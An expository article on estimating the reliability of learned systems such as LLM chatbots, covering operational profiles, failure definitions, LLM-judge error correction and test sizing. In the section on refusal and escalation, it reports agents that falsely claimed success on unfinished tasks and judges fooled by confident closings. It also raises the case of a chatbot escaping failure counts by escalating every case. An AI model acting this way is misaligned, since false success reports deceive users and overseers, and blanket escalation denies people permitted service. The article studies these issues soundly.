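# Assessing the reliability of learned software by sampling inputs and by tracking failures over time

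## What reliability means and the two ways of estimating it

Software reliability is the probability that a program works without failure for a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Engineers began to model it in the early 1970s by adapting mathematics they already used for hardware, and the same methods are now used for learned systems. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes largely from parameters fitted to data rather than written rules. Examples include image classifiers, self-driving vehicles, large language models, and agents that run on them.

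Assessors estimate reliability in two ways. In input-domain assessment, they run the system on test inputs and count the failures, which gives the chance of failure per use. The test inputs must relate to real use in a known way, and the simplest approach is to sample them at the frequencies expected from users. In time-domain assessment, they record when failures occur as the system is used and model the failure rate, including how it falls as developers make repairs. This gives the number of failures per hour, mile or other unit. If the software does not change, both figures can describe the same reliability.

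### The basic terms

*Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) uses the definition in a 1991 American standard, which ties reliability to a period of time and an environment. *Software Quality Engineering* (Tian, 2007) widens the period to "a specific time period or input set", so a claim may cover the next thousand inputs or the next thousand hours. *Important Milestones in Software Reliability Modeling* (Gokhale, Marinos and Trivedi) describes a stricter view, held by some writers, that scores a program one if it is correct and zero if it is not. A program that fails daily and one that fails once a century would both score zero, so the score is little help to a buyer comparing them.

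A billing-support chatbot can illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose a telephone company runs a language model that reads a customer's account summary and the company's policy documents, then answers questions about bills. It can recommend a human colleague but cannot change an account. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses a service of this kind as its example, but the figures for it below are invented.

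A *demand* is one bounded request for service, here one conversation about one billing question. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which the assessor counts failures, such as 2,000 conversations or 40 hours of service. For a vehicle it may be measured in trips or miles, and for a language model in tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. A *failure* is an event in which the system does not deliver the required service, as when the chatbot tells a customer who owes forty pounds that she owes nothing. A *fault* is the defect that causes a failure, perhaps a wrong rule about plan changes that the model learned in training. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of demands and conditions in actual use. It includes, for example, how often customers ask about late fees, which languages they use and what types of account they have. A *frozen version* is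 a system whose weights, prompts, tools and settings stay unchanged during the assessment.

Estimating reliability also requires an *oracle*, a human or automatic procedure for deciding whether a failure occurred. In Lyu's older definition, a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. Zhao's newer definition separates the failure from the judgement about it, because an oracle can miss failures and can also mark acceptable answers as failures. This separation matters for a chatbot because the service has failed a customer who is given a wrong figure, even if she leaves satisfied and perceives no failure.

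The unit of exposure depends on the system. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say that a failure rate suits systems that continuously control something dangerous, while a probability of failure on demand suits systems that act only when called upon, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. Flight-control software falls between the two. Its risk is highest at take-off and landing, so they suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour.

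### From a profile to a failure rate

Write P(x) for the probability that the next demand is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the frozen system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability p, the chance that a demand drawn from the operational profile ends in failure, is the sum over all demands:

p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Zhao states this sum for dangerous failures of a safety function, but it holds for any class of failure that the assessor defines. If the system handles r demands per unit of time, the failure rate λ, the expected number of failures in that unit, is

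λ = p · r

For the chatbot, assume five kinds of demand, each of which always passes or always fails.

| Kind of conversation | P(x) | F(x) | P(x) · F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a charge | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Say when a payment is due | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| Dispute a late fee | 0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| Dispute a bill after a mid-month change of plan | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Ask about a refund on a closed account | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 |
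| Total | 1.000 | | 0.020 |

The failure probability is 0.02 per conversation. At 50 conversations an hour the failure rate is one per hour.

Suppose two teams measure the same frozen chatbot. The first draws 2,000 test conversations from the profile and should expect 40 failures, or 0.02 per conversation. The second watches the live service for 40 hours, during which about 2,000 conversations arrive, and should also expect 40 failures, or one per hour. Dividing that rate by 50 conversations an hour gives 0.02 again. Both counts will vary by chance, typically between 28 and 52, but neither team has a systematic advantage.

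The reliability figures also nearly agree. The probability that 100 successive conversations all succeed is (1 − 0.02)^100, or 0.133. The probability of two hours without a failure is e^(−λt) with λ = 1 and t = 2, which is 0.135. The figures differ slightly because the number of conversations in two hours is only approximately 100.

The same total failure rate can also be divided by fault. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield describe a fault's failure rate as the total probability, per unit of time, of the inputs that activate it, and they add the rates of all the faults to get the program's rate. The plan-change fault contributes 0.9 failures an hour and the refund fault 0.1.

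This agreement depends on a fixed profile. If the chatbot moved to a company whose customers change plans five times as often, such disputes would make up 9% of conversations, and plain questions about charges would make up a correspondingly smaller share. The failure probability would rise to 0.092 and the rate to 4.6 an hour, even though the software was the same. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini treat reliability as a property of a product in a particular environment, and remark that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another.

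The software version must also stay fixed. If developers repair the plan-change fault halfway through the 40 hours, the failure rate drops from 1 an hour to 0.1 an hour, and the average over the whole period is not the failure rate of either version.

When failures on different demands are dependent, p and λ can still be converted into each other, but neither is enough to calculate the probability of failure-free operation. Suppose that a shared document store goes down about once in 1,000 conversations, and each outage makes 20 successive conversations fail. The average failure probability is still close to 0.02 and the rate close to one an hour, but the chance of 100 clean conversations in a row is about 0.89, compared with 0.13 if failures were independent. 2,000 linked conversations also provide less evidence about reliability than 2,000 independent ones.

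### Why a deterministic program needs probability

Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue that the failures a user meets are uncertain even if every instruction in the program executes with perfect regularity. The assessor does not know which inputs will arrive next, or which of the untried inputs would fail. If the failing inputs were known, the developers could use that knowledge to repair the fault. Newcomers to the subject often object that a program either contains a fault or does not, and that an input which makes it fail once will make it fail every time. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but explain that when engineers call software failures "systematic", the word correctly describes only how a fault turns into a failure once the right input arrives, and not the sequence of failures that a user meets.

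Linger, in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, reaches the same conclusion by analogy with factory quality control. Inspectors sample machined parts because each part differs slightly from the next. Copies of a program are identical bit for bit, so sampling them would be pointless. Executions do vary, so the population to sample is the practically endless set of ways people may use the product.

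Language models add another source of chance. Many services sample each token randomly, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Results can also vary between equivalent wordings. Zhao contrasts a calculator that ignores spaces, and so treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same calculation, with a chatbot that may answer one phrasing of a request correctly and another wrongly. Each row in the table can then be a mix of passes and failures. The formula still works if F(x) becomes the probability of failure on a demand of kind x, anywhere between 0 and 1, with wordings weighted by how often customers use them.

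### Finding faults and estimating failures

People test software for two purposes, and a number that is useful for one can be misleading for the other. Debug testing looks for failures so that developers can diagnose and fix the faults behind them, and it favours hard and suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and checks whether the evidence supports a stated claim about failures in use. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor makes the pupil repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, and acceptance testing to the driving test, where the examiner follows a protocol that resembles ordinary driving.

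A debug tester of the chatbot might write 1,000 awkward conversations about plan changes and closed accounts and see 700 fail. Those failures are useful for finding faults, but they give no estimate of the 2% failure rate that customers experience. An acceptance tester who draws 1,000 conversations from the profile should expect about 20 failures, 18 of them from the one plan-change fault. She gets a usable estimate of the failure rate but learns little about new faults. One test campaign can serve both debugging and acceptance only if the tester records how much more often each case appeared in the test than it would in use, and corrects the estimate for the difference.

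Cleanroom, the IBM development process that Linger describes, gave the two jobs to separate people. Its certification team knew the software's expected usage in depth but knew nothing about its internal design. The team measured quality and sent poor software back to the developers.

The best-known evidence that the distinction matters comes from a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products by Ed Adams of IBM. Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that collections of fault reports seldom record how much the software was used, but IBM had this information because it charged by machine usage. Adams could therefore relate faults to running time, and he found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. Engineers can observe such rare failures because many machines run the same code. On 1,000 machines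 in constant use, one of these faults would cause a failure about every five years.

A few faults, by contrast, caused most of the failures. Linger reports that failure rates varied by about four orders of magnitude and that fewer than 3% of the errors caused nearly two-thirds of reported failures. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) attributes most observed failures to around 2% of faults.

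In Zhao's example, repairing 100 faults that each surface once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Repairing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A program with hundreds of known faults can therefore be more reliable than one with three, and the number of faults a developer has fixed doesn't measure the gain in reliability unless each fault is weighted by how often use activates it. Repairs can also do harm. Hatton cites findings that about one correction in seven was itself faulty.

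Because of this spread, inputs drawn from the profile tend to expose the frequent faults first, while tests that aim to cover every part of the code expose frequent and rare faults in no particular order. Linger reports that usage-based testing was more than 20 times as effective as coverage testing at lengthening the mean time to failure. He was writing from the IBM centre that taught the method, so the figure would need independent confirmation, but Adams's data also lead one to expect usage-based testing to be more effective.

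Adams measured hand-written code, and his figure of one third may not hold for a trained model, whose faults are hard even to separate and count. Whether a fault counts as rare also depends on how much the software is used. Hatton observes that in products that quickly build up many years of execution, a much larger share of the faults will eventually cause failures. A fault that spoils one conversation in ten million would probably never matter to the telephone company, but it would occur ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

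### Two families of model

Time-domain models came to dominate the field. They derive partly from hardware models, and Lyu traces them to a 1956 model from Northrop Aircraft that tracked how engineering changes improved a complex system. Gokhale and colleagues credit Jelinski and Moranda with the first model for software, in 1972. In their model, a program starts with a fixed but unknown number of faults, all equally likely to cause a failure, and each failure leads to the perfect removal of one fault. The failure rate therefore falls by the same amount each time. Adams's findings contradict the assumption that all faults are equal, and later models allow each fault its own rate.

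Gokhale and colleagues classify these reliability growth models, which describe how the failure rate falls as developers find and repair faults, by their mathematical form. In Markov models, the failure rate depends on how many faults remain. In semi-Markov models, it also depends on the time since the last failure. Non-homogeneous Poisson models describe the expected number of failures as a smooth curve over time, without tracking individual faults.

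Early modellers used calendar time. In 1975 John Musa argued that they should use execution time, the time the processor spends on the program, and Lyu reports substantial evidence that this improved predictions. Calendar time is misleading when usage changes. If the chatbot's traffic doubles to 100 conversations an hour, failures double to two an hour, and a manager counting failures per hour would conclude that the software has deteriorated, though the failure probability per conversation is still 0.02. Where execution time is unavailable, Lyu allows natural units such as transactions. For a learned system that often means counting demands, which brings the time-domain method close to the input-domain one.

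Input-domain models are simpler in form. In Nelson's model, as Tian presents it, the assessor runs n inputs drawn at random from the operational profile, without making repairs between runs, and estimates reliability per run as 1 − f/n, where f is the number of failures. The Brown–Lipow variant divides the inputs into groups, estimates a failure proportion in each and weights the groups by their probability in use. Gokhale and colleagues class both the input-domain approach and fault seeding as data-domain models. In fault seeding, testers plant known faults in a program and use the share they find to estimate how many original faults remain. This gives a bug count, which Adams's data show to be a weak measure of reliability.

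Lyu sets input-based models aside because runs may differ widely in length, so the proportion of successful runs can mislead, and because the result does not combine with the time-based figures for hardware. In Tian's more even comparison, input-domain models state the operational profile explicitly but give a snapshot that handles change poorly, while time-domain models track change but are valid only if their assumptions hold.

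Lyu's first objection matters little for an image classifier, because every run processes one image. It is serious for an agent that may finish one task in three steps and another in three hundred.

### Benchmark accuracy, safety and security

A benchmark score is the proportion of selected tasks that a model gets right under a fixed scoring procedure. It has the same form as Nelson's estimate, but the tasks are usually not tied to an operational profile. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get about 87% correct answers, while a user with the reverse mix would get about 59%. Both mixes are hypothetical, and without measuring the mix in actual use, we can't calculate from the two scores how often users will encounter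 failures. A benchmark can contribute to a reliability claim once someone has justified the match between its tasks and the intended use, defined failure, and stated the uncertainty of the estimate.

Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. A chatbot that often asks customers to repeat themselves is unreliable but harmless. One that fails only once in 100,000 conversations may be reliable but still unsafe if that failure discloses a stranger's account. Security is protection against threats, including people who want the system to fail. An attacker searches for demands on which F(x) is 1 and sends those, however rare they are in the operational profile, so a low average failure probability does not bound the attacker's chance of success.

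## Defining what counts as one use and one failure

Before gathering data, an assessor has to decide whose use the result will describe, which version of the system it covers, what counts as one demand, which failures count and how strong the evidence must be. Zhao combines these choices in one acceptance claim for a billing-support chatbot. The company accepts a named version, for a stated population of customers, only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a severe failure per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. If the company repeated the assessment many times, the bound would fall below the true probability in no more than about 5% of the repeats.

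Suppose, as in Zhao's hypothetical example, that the tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The chatbot does not pass, although the estimate is under the 2.5% limit. The company lacks the evidence to rule out a true probability above 2.5%, but the result does not show that the probability is that high. If conversations are independent and the oracle is perfect, 12 failures in 667 conversations produce almost exactly these figures. At the same failure rate, the company would need about 1,450 conversations, with 26 failures, to bring the bound just under 2.5%. It should fix the number of conversations in advance, because stopping as soon as the bound drops below the limit raises the chance of accepting a bad system.

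### Whose use and which version

An incident at the AI company Anthropic shows why both choices matter. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which degraded the responses. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. For customers who reached the same model through cloud services, the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A failure probability measured on one of these three services could have been badly wrong for users of another.

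Two more bugs in the same weeks disrupted how some servers chose tokens. Anthropic blamed infrastructure alone for the degradation, which its own evaluations had missed. A frozen version must therefore also fix the serving system around the model, which for Zhao includes retrieval, filters, caching and routing. Deployed services keep changing. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had traced a later decline in its programming tool, Claude Code, to three separate changes. An outside assessor who cannot see the configuration should at least record the test dates and the route used to reach the model. The scoring rules and the oracle need their own version numbers, because a change in either can alter the measured figure while the service stays the same.

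### Choosing the unit

The best unit of use is usually the smallest piece of service that matters on its own to the person relying on the system. For an image classifier, that is almost always one image. For vehicles and language models, there are more units to choose from.

| System | Unit | What the figure describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Image | Wrong labels per image | Near-duplicate images add little new evidence |
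| Vehicle | Trip | How often a journey goes wrong | Long trips carry more risk than short ones |
| Vehicle | Mile | Events over a fleet's total driving | City and motorway miles differ in risk |
| Language model | Response | How often one message is wrong | Whether the customer's problem was solved |
| Language model | Conversation | How often the customer is failed | Long conversations give more chances to fail |

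One failure per 10,000 miles is about one in 2,000 five-mile trips, but one in 200 fifty-mile trips. A passenger can't convert between failures per mile and failures per trip without knowing how long the trips are. For agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also suggests measuring use by hours of task time or by the number of tool calls, which are requests an agent makes to other software.

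The same chatbot logs can give quite different failure rates, depending on whether each response or each conversation counts as one use. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations with five responses each, reviewers find serious errors in 100 of the 5,000 responses, or 2.0%. Those errors fall in only 40 conversations, because the chatbot tends to repeat its mistakes. The reviewers pass 10 of the 40 because the chatbot corrects itself before the customer leaves, and they fail the other 30. They also fail 15 of the remaining 960 conversations, in which every response is accurate but the customer never gets an answer to the question. In total, 45 conversations fail, or 4.5%. Both rates are correct, but only the rate per response is under a 2.5% limit.

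A similar gap appeared in real use during Anthropic's incident. Even in the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, but about 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message misrouted. Because routing was "sticky", follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, and some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests.

A conversation needs a defined start and end. In Zhao's example, it starts with a new billing dispute and ends when the chatbot gives an adequate answer, the chatbot escalates to a human, the customer abandons the conversation, or the conversation reaches a preset length limit. The assessor must decide how to score each ending and what the chatbot may remember afterwards. Abandonment is hard to score because a customer may leave satisfied or in despair, and many who leave in despair report nothing.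 The assessor also needs a rule for repeat contacts. If a customer returns the next day about the same bill and the company counts this as a new demand, it may record one failure and one success for a dispute that the customer sees as a single bad experience.

### Severity, refusal and escalation

Minor failures, such as an awkward phrase, should be counted separately from serious ones, such as a leaked account balance. Zhao suggests that failures of severity 3 or higher might include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account information and a false statement that a dispute has been resolved. A company could also set a separate, much lower limit for disclosures, so that a low rate of ordinary billing errors could not offset them.

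Changing the definition of failure can reverse a comparison between systems. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scored the same agent runs on simulated retail customer service in two ways. Under the original rule, a run succeeded if the agent achieved the required result. Under the stricter rule, the agent also had to follow procedure, for instance by not skipping a required policy check. GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2's from 61% to 27% and Mistral's from 68% to 16%, so Mistral ranked above Kimi-K2 under the original rule but below it under the stricter one. The stricter scores depend partly on a language model's judgements, which reviewers found correct in 89.3% of 150 checked cases.

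Pan and colleagues agree that a definition of failure should cover unacceptable processes such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches. They also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. That seems too strict for the billing chatbot, whose customers need only the right figure. It makes more sense where unsound reasoning that succeeded by luck would be dangerous the next time.

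They also argue that a system behaves reliably if it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and then abstains or passes the case to a human. Whether such cases count as failures can greatly change the failure probability. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models from eight families. In 1,730 of them, or 17.5%, the database ended in the wrong state. The agent claimed success in 616 of these runs, and in 753 it admitted that it could not finish or handed over to a human. The other 361 were ambiguous. If only false claims of success count as failures, the failure probability is 6.2% rather than 17.5%, or 9.9% with the ambiguous cases included.

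If escalation never counted as a failure, a chatbot could avoid failing by passing every customer to a human. The billing service could sensibly accept escalation when the documents do not answer the question or when the customer needs to change the account, which the chatbot cannot do. Escalation would count as a failure when the chatbot had everything it needed to answer. The company should also publish the share of conversations escalated, since even justified escalations take up staff time. The same goes for refusals. Zhao cites a study in which models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers.

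### Correcting for an imperfect oracle

Suppose that 1% of conversations fail, and that the oracle detects 90% of failures but also flags 2% of acceptable conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 198 of the 9,900 acceptable conversations. That makes 288 flagged conversations, so the measured failure rate is 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. More than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

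Write p for the true failure probability, d for the detection rate, a for the false-alarm rate and r for the reported share. Then

r = p · d + (1 − p) · a = a + p · (d − a)

and rearranging gives

p = (r − a) / (d − a)

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.01, the true failure rate. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers.

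*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true share of failures, p. The reported share of failures is too high when p is below a / (a + 1 − d), which is one in six for this oracle, and too low when p is above that value. Without the correction, a service with few failures will therefore look worse than it is.

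The correction is least dependable for such services. Real failures contribute only 0.88 percentage points to the reported 2.88%, and false alarms account for the other 2 points or so. If the assessor puts the false-alarm rate at 1.5%, the corrected failure probability is 1.56%. At 2.5% it is 0.43%, and at 3% it is below zero. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the corrected probability only from 1% to 1.13%.

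Assessors have to estimate both rates by comparing the oracle with human labels, and Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the result. In the notation used here it is

Var(p) ≈ [ r(1 − r)/n + p² · d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − p)² · a(1 − a)/m₀ ] / (d − a)²

where n is the number of conversations that the oracle has judged, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failed and acceptable conversations that humans have labelled. With n = 10,000, m₁ = 100 and m₀ = 1,000, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points, so a 95% interval around the estimate of 1% runs from about zero to 2%. Judging an unlimited number of further conversations automatically would cut the standard error only to 0.50, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. If experts instead labelled 1,100 randomly chosen conversations and ignored the oracle, it would be 0.30.

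Lee and colleagues found the same disadvantage in practice. They tested seven current models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None gave a more precise result than using the same number of human labels directly, although the strongest came close. Judges are most likely to help when about half the answers are good, and a service seeking certification is far from that level. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports an outright failure on a film catalogue with only three labelled examples of one kind, where three of the four corrected shares were negative.

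The variance also grows quickly as the denominator d − a shrinks. This difference, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect oracle and 0 for one that flags good and bad conversations equally often. J is more informative than accuracy when failures are rare, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues. For example, if 1% of conversations fail, an oracle that passes every conversation is 99% accurate but has a J of 0.

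### How often model judges are wrong

Many developers use a second language model as the oracle, and some recent judges score very well on the usual measures. *D3-Gym* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with one human annotator on 52 outputs from data-analysis tasks and found 92% agreement. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT 5.6-Terra agreed with human judges on 94% of 80 computer tasks. Neither model passed any work that humans had marked as failing.

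Both judges, however, rejected good work, about 13% of it in the first comparison and 5 of 20 tasks in the second. *D3-Gym* treats this strictness as desirable, which is reasonable when the aim is to keep bad examples out of a collection, but it would badly distort a reliability estimate. A service with a true failure probability of 1% would appear to fail about 14% of the time under the first judge and 26% under the second. The judges' false-alarm rates come from only about 30 and 20 acceptable items, and could be lower on routine billing questions.

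Other judges are too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias", in which judges recognise correct answers well but wrong ones badly. Advani found that judges were poor at telling false claims of success from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, none of five judge models scored above 0.65 with any kind of prompt tested, even when the prompt included the full task specification. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better, but where an agent is supposed to change a record, checking the record is still safer than relying on a judge.

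An oracle can also fail because of the software around the judge. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent in commercial use. Its automatic release check flagged none of 100 simulated conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge model's notes often described such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping baskets, but filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. The release check also never read the judge's scores. The correction cannot be used here because it would divide zero by zero. The judge also had the most trouble catching problems that showed only when reviewers compared several turns. This is a reason to match the oracle to the unit, since a judge that scores single responses is poorly suited to counting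 failed conversations.

A judge's error rates also depend on its prompt and on the order in which it sees the answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge whose prompt contained mostly examples of accepted answers accepted 86% of the answers in one test, while the human consensus accepted 56.5%. With mostly rejected examples, its acceptance rate came within 1.5 points of the humans', but only because its 33 wrongful acceptances and 30 wrongful rejections among 200 answers nearly cancelled out. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing were swapped. Taking a majority vote among several judges helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

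Assessors should measure a judge's error rates again for each system, and preferably for each version, because the rates can differ between systems. Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's chance of error depends only on whether an answer is truly right or wrong, which would let an assessor measure the rates once and reuse them for other systems, even ones that fail more or less often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on biology questions and found that it failed badly. One judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind.

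Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++, which starts from the share of failures that humans find in a labelled sample and uses the judge only to refine that estimate. If the judge is poor, the method reverts to the human estimate. But the labelled sample must resemble actual use, so an assessor cannot fill it with known failures.

When failures are rare, people can also check everything that the judge flags. Among the 10,000 example conversations, reviewers would read the 288 flagged ones and discard the 198 false alarms, so the false-alarm rate would no longer matter. They would then check a random 1,000 unflagged conversations for missed failures. If they found none, they could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1.2% of the 10,000 had failed. Reviewers should not see the judge's verdicts while they work, because seeing them can draw reviewers towards agreement.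 *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdicts.

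## Estimating failure probability by sampling inputs from an operational profile

Once an assessor has settled the claim, the unit of use and the oracle, she can estimate the failure probability. She builds an operational profile, draws test demands from it at random, and runs a frozen version of the system on each one. She then has the oracle judge the outcomes and calculates an upper bound on the failure probability. The method builds on the input-domain model that E. C. Nelson developed at the American company TRW in the 1970s, in which the estimate is the share of runs that fail.

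The calculation depends on conditions that Zhao lists for a simple safety function. Successive demands must be independent draws from one stable profile, the configuration must stay fixed, the system must return to the same starting state before each test, and the oracle must be accurate. Conversations that share a memory or a document store might not be independent.

If developers repair a fault after test 1,500, the count for the repaired version restarts at zero. The assessor should then draw fresh demands, because the developers have seen the old ones and may have tuned the system to pass them.

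### Building the profile

In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, John Musa (1993) of AT&T Bell Laboratories describes a systematic way to build a profile, starting with the organisations that acquire the system and narrowing down to the tasks that the software carries out. The table uses invented figures to show one branch of a profile for a supplier that sells a billing chatbot to several telephone companies.

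| Step | What the assessor lists | One branch | Share within the step above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Organisations that acquire the system | The largest telephone company | 0.60 |
| Users | Groups of people who use it | Household account holders | 0.80 |
| Modes | Conditions that change the pattern of use | Ordinary days, not the week after a price rise | 0.90 |
| Functions | Tasks as users see them | Dispute a late fee | 0.13 |
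| Operations | Tasks as the software performs them | Dispute that needs an archived policy | 0.25 |

Multiplying the five shares gives 0.014, so this operation makes up 1.4% of all conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations should include about 42 of this kind. The assessor repeats the multiplication for every branch, and the results must add up to one.

Functions and operations differ because the software may have several ways of handling what users regard as one task. Slides by Musa (1999) give the example of Fone Follower, a call-forwarding product. One of its operations, with a probability of 0.18, is a voice call to a subscriber who has no pager and answers the phone. The caller doesn't know or care whether the subscriber has a pager, but the software follows a different path if there is one. Some operations are not requested by any user. StickyMinds' *more reliable software faster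 and cheaper* lists an audit of part of the phone number database among the operations of the same product, and a profile built only from callers' requests would omit it.

The frequencies in an operational profile usually come from records of an earlier version or a similar system, but engineers have to estimate them for new features. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, warn that this may take special studies of existing systems. They also expect the work to improve the requirements, because engineers must ask customers how they will use the product.

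When operations are too numerous to list, Lyu allows assessors to group inputs into broader domains. Grouping is difficult for an image classifier because nobody can easily predict which images the network will treat alike. Testers usually collect a large set of unlabeled real images from the place of use and use it as a substitute for the profile. A profile is even harder to define for a general-purpose model, because its supplier cannot list in advance what people will ask.

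### How many tests

Suppose that the system passes every test. If its failure probability is p, the chance of n independent passes is (1 − p)^n. The assessor wants n to be large enough that a system exactly at the limit would pass every test no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995, and for 1 in 10,000 it is 29,956. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many tests. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each conversation, judging them all takes about 250 hours for the first limit and 2,500 hours for the second.

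A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A chatbot that fails once in 2,000 conversations has half the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, but only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance, a chatbot would need to fail only about once in 28,000 conversations. The assessor can allow one failure if she plans for 4,742 tests from the start, which raises the first chatbot's chance of passing to 31%. With a fixed test plan, she can't extend the campaign after seeing a failure in the first 2,995 tests.

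When failures occur, the upper bound is the value of p at which f or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k) = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to f

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. With 2,995 tests, it gives the following results.

| Failures | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
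|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

The textbook shortcut of adding about two standard errors to the estimate does not work when no failures have been observed. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the shortcut gives an upper bound of zero on the failure probability, however many tests were run.

A Bayesian assessor starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses her beliefs about p before testing. The prior is usually a beta distribution with parameters a and b, because after f failures in n tests the updated distribution is also a beta, with parameters a + f and b + n − f. If she starts by treating all values of p as equally likely (a = b = 1), 2,994 tests without a failure give a 95% probability that p is below 1 in 1,000. The classical bound requires one more test and does not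 give a probability that p is below that value.

The number of clean tests needed depends on the prior, even when the prior is meant to be neutral. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, sets a and b to one half and requires only about 1,920. Earlier evidence can also reduce the number. If the assessor counts a previous version's record as 1,000 clean tests, she needs 1,994 new ones under the uniform prior, but a retrained model may fail where its predecessor succeeded, in which case the earlier tests should not count. Zhao therefore lists conservative Bayesian methods among the options. In these, the assessor commits only to a belief she can defend, such as 90% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, and calculates with the least favourable prior that fits it.

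### Dividing use into strata

A single count of failures does not show where they occur. The Brown–Lipow variant of Nelson's model keeps this information by dividing demands into groups, called strata. In the next example, two companies use the same chatbot.

| Kind of conversation | Failure probability | Share at company A | Contribution | Share at company B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
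| Routine question | 0.2% | 0.70 | 0.14% | 0.50 | 0.10% |
| Fee dispute | 1% | 0.25 | 0.25% | 0.30 | 0.30% |
| Plan-change dispute | 10% | 0.05 | 0.50% | 0.20 | 2.00% |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.89% | 1.00 | 2.40% |

Company B can calculate its own failure probability from company A's tests if conversations within each stratum are alike at the two companies. To do so, it needs company A's results for each stratum, not just the total of 0.89%.

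Stratifying can also save tests. If W is a stratum's share of use, p its failure probability and n its number of tests, the variance of the overall estimate is the sum over strata of

W² · p(1 − p) / n

Suppose company A can run 1,000 tests. If it divides them among the strata in proportion to use (700, 250 and 50), the standard error is 0.29 percentage points. Neyman allocation minimizes the variance by making each stratum's number of tests proportional to W · √(p(1 − p)). This gives roughly 440, 350 and 210 tests and lowers the standard error to 0.22 points. Proportional allocation would need about 1,650 tests to reach the same standard error.

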